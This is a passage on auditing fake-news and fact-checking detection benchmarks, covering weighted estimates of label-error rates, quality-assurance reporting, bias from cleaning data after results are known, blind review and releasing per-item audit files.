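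The 50 predictions aren't a simple random sample, which affects both the chance of finding an error and the estimate of the error rate. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 claims have wrong labels and detector A matches 850 labels. If A gives the right verdict on 8 of the 10 mislabelled claims, those 8 are among its 150 "incorrect" predictions, and the chance of finding at least one wrong label by inspection is nearly 80%. If A has learned the benchmark's mistakes and matches all 10 wrong labels, those claims are among its 850 "correct" predictions, and the chance is only about 26%.

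To estimate the error rate, the researcher has to weight each group by its share of the test set. Suppose 1 of the 25 "correct" predictions and 10 of the 25 "incorrect" ones turn out to have a wrong label. The raw rate is 11 out of 50, or 22%, but the incorrect predictions make up half of the inspected items and only 15% of the test set. The weighted estimate is

0.85 × 1/25 + 0.15 × 10/25 = 9.4%

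This estimate has a margin of error of about seven points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 25 correct predictions, because each represents 34 claims in the test set. The inspection is therefore better for finding the kinds of problems a benchmark has than for estimating how common they are.

### Evaluation Quality Assurance

Thibault and colleagues place the inspection in quality assessment, the first part of Evaluation Quality Assurance. The inspection covers the data and scoring procedure as well as the results, and they recommend adding quantitative checks such as their keyword, date and feasibility tests.

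In the second part, assurance limitations, researchers state which problems their checks could not rule out and how the test differs from the detector's intended use. If a detector is meant to work in many countries but the benchmark covers only one, they should say so. In a good example of such a statement, Singh and colleagues report the share of labels that disagreed with their audit and warn that the people who write and rate Community Notes may underrepresent some regions, languages and viewpoints.

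Thibault and colleagues were inspired by datasheets, the standard descriptions that many builders publish with a new dataset. They want similar care from researchers who use existing datasets, whom documentation schemes often leave out. For example, the rubric in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) records whether experts, non-experts or machines checked a dataset, but it applies only to datasets that a paper introduces.

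Some researchers want papers to discuss their benchmark audit in the methods section because the conclusions depend on it, and they fear that a long appendix would be treated as an afterthought. They argue that even one paragraph could make results much more valid. Authors would benefit too, since reviewers sometimes reject a good detector for scoring below a baseline that exploits a shortcut. To be more than a formality, the paragraph must give figures that a reader can check, such as the number of items inspected and the faults found.

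There is little sign so far that researchers have adopted the practice by name. In *From Veracity to Diffusion*, Savatteri, Vidal-Gorène and Cafiero (2025) cite Thibault and colleagues on how sensitive detection results are to data quality. However, they take the labels of two news datasets as given, and they do not inspect items or split the data by event or publisher. Their best classifier has an F1 of 0.988 on one of the datasets, EVONS, and they describe fake-news detection as a well-behaved benchmark. Classifiers can exploit celebrities' names in the other dataset, FakeNewsNet, so a check for shortcuts would have been worthwhile.

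Some recent papers already follow much of this practice. Pavlíček and colleagues disclose that they used all 293 of their claims while developing their system and read its errors on many of them. They point out that always answering "refuted" would score 66% on their AVeriTeC claims. They estimate uncertainty by resampling whole families of related claims, because their 100 FEVER claims form only 43 families.

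Reporting is also patchy in neighbouring fields. *BenchMarker* (2026) surveyed 39 papers from 2013 to 2025 that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control.

### Cleaning after the results are known

Researchers who clean a benchmark after seeing the scores can unintentionally favour their own detector. They can do this by rechecking only the labels that the detector contradicts, or through choices that look harmless. For example, if they can choose whether to keep ambiguous items, whether to keep unverifiable items, and whether to report accuracy or macro F1, they have eight versions of the result to pick from.

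The best protection is to publish dated rules before running the detectors. The rules should state which items reviewers will read, what justifies a correction or removal, which score is the main one and when the review will stop. If evaluators discover a problem later, they should disclose when they made each change. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, reports that selected questions were audited only after the models had been evaluated, and that full review by several groups was still incomplete. Pavlíček and colleagues defined some of their analyses after the runs and call their negative findings exploratory. They then repeated part of the comparison on 714 claims they had not used before, which is stronger evidence than further work on the old claims could provide.

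Blind review hides the recorded label and every detector's verdict from reviewers so that they don't defer to a model. If the list contains only suspicious items, though, reviewers may still guess that something is wrong with each one. The evaluator can avoid this by shuffling the random sample and the discordant items into a single list.

Repeated cleaning creates a different problem: it tends to remove hard claims, because they are the most likely to look ambiguous. Suppose detector A is right on 95% of 800 easy claims and 60% of 200 hard ones, while detector B is right on 95% and 50%. A leads by 88% to 86%. After two rounds of cleaning, each removing 30% of the remaining hard claims, 98 hard claims are left and the scores are 91.2% and 90.1%. Both detectors appear to have improved, and A's lead has shrunk from 2.0 points to 1.1, although neither detector has changed. Evaluators can limit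 this effect by requiring a specific reason for each removal, such as a written explanation of a second way to interpret the claim. They should also keep the removed items as a separate test set, as Seo and colleagues did with GrayFacts.

Others can check an audit only if they have its data. When Xiao and Mayer looked for the materials behind 50 papers, they contacted 27 authors whose data or code they couldn't find. Nine replied, and six of those provided code or partial data. An evaluator can avoid this problem by releasing one file with a row for each item, giving the original label, any new label with its date and reason, each reviewer's separate verdict, and every detector's prediction. Anyone who later finds another wrong label can correct that row and recalculate the scores without rerunning the detectors.
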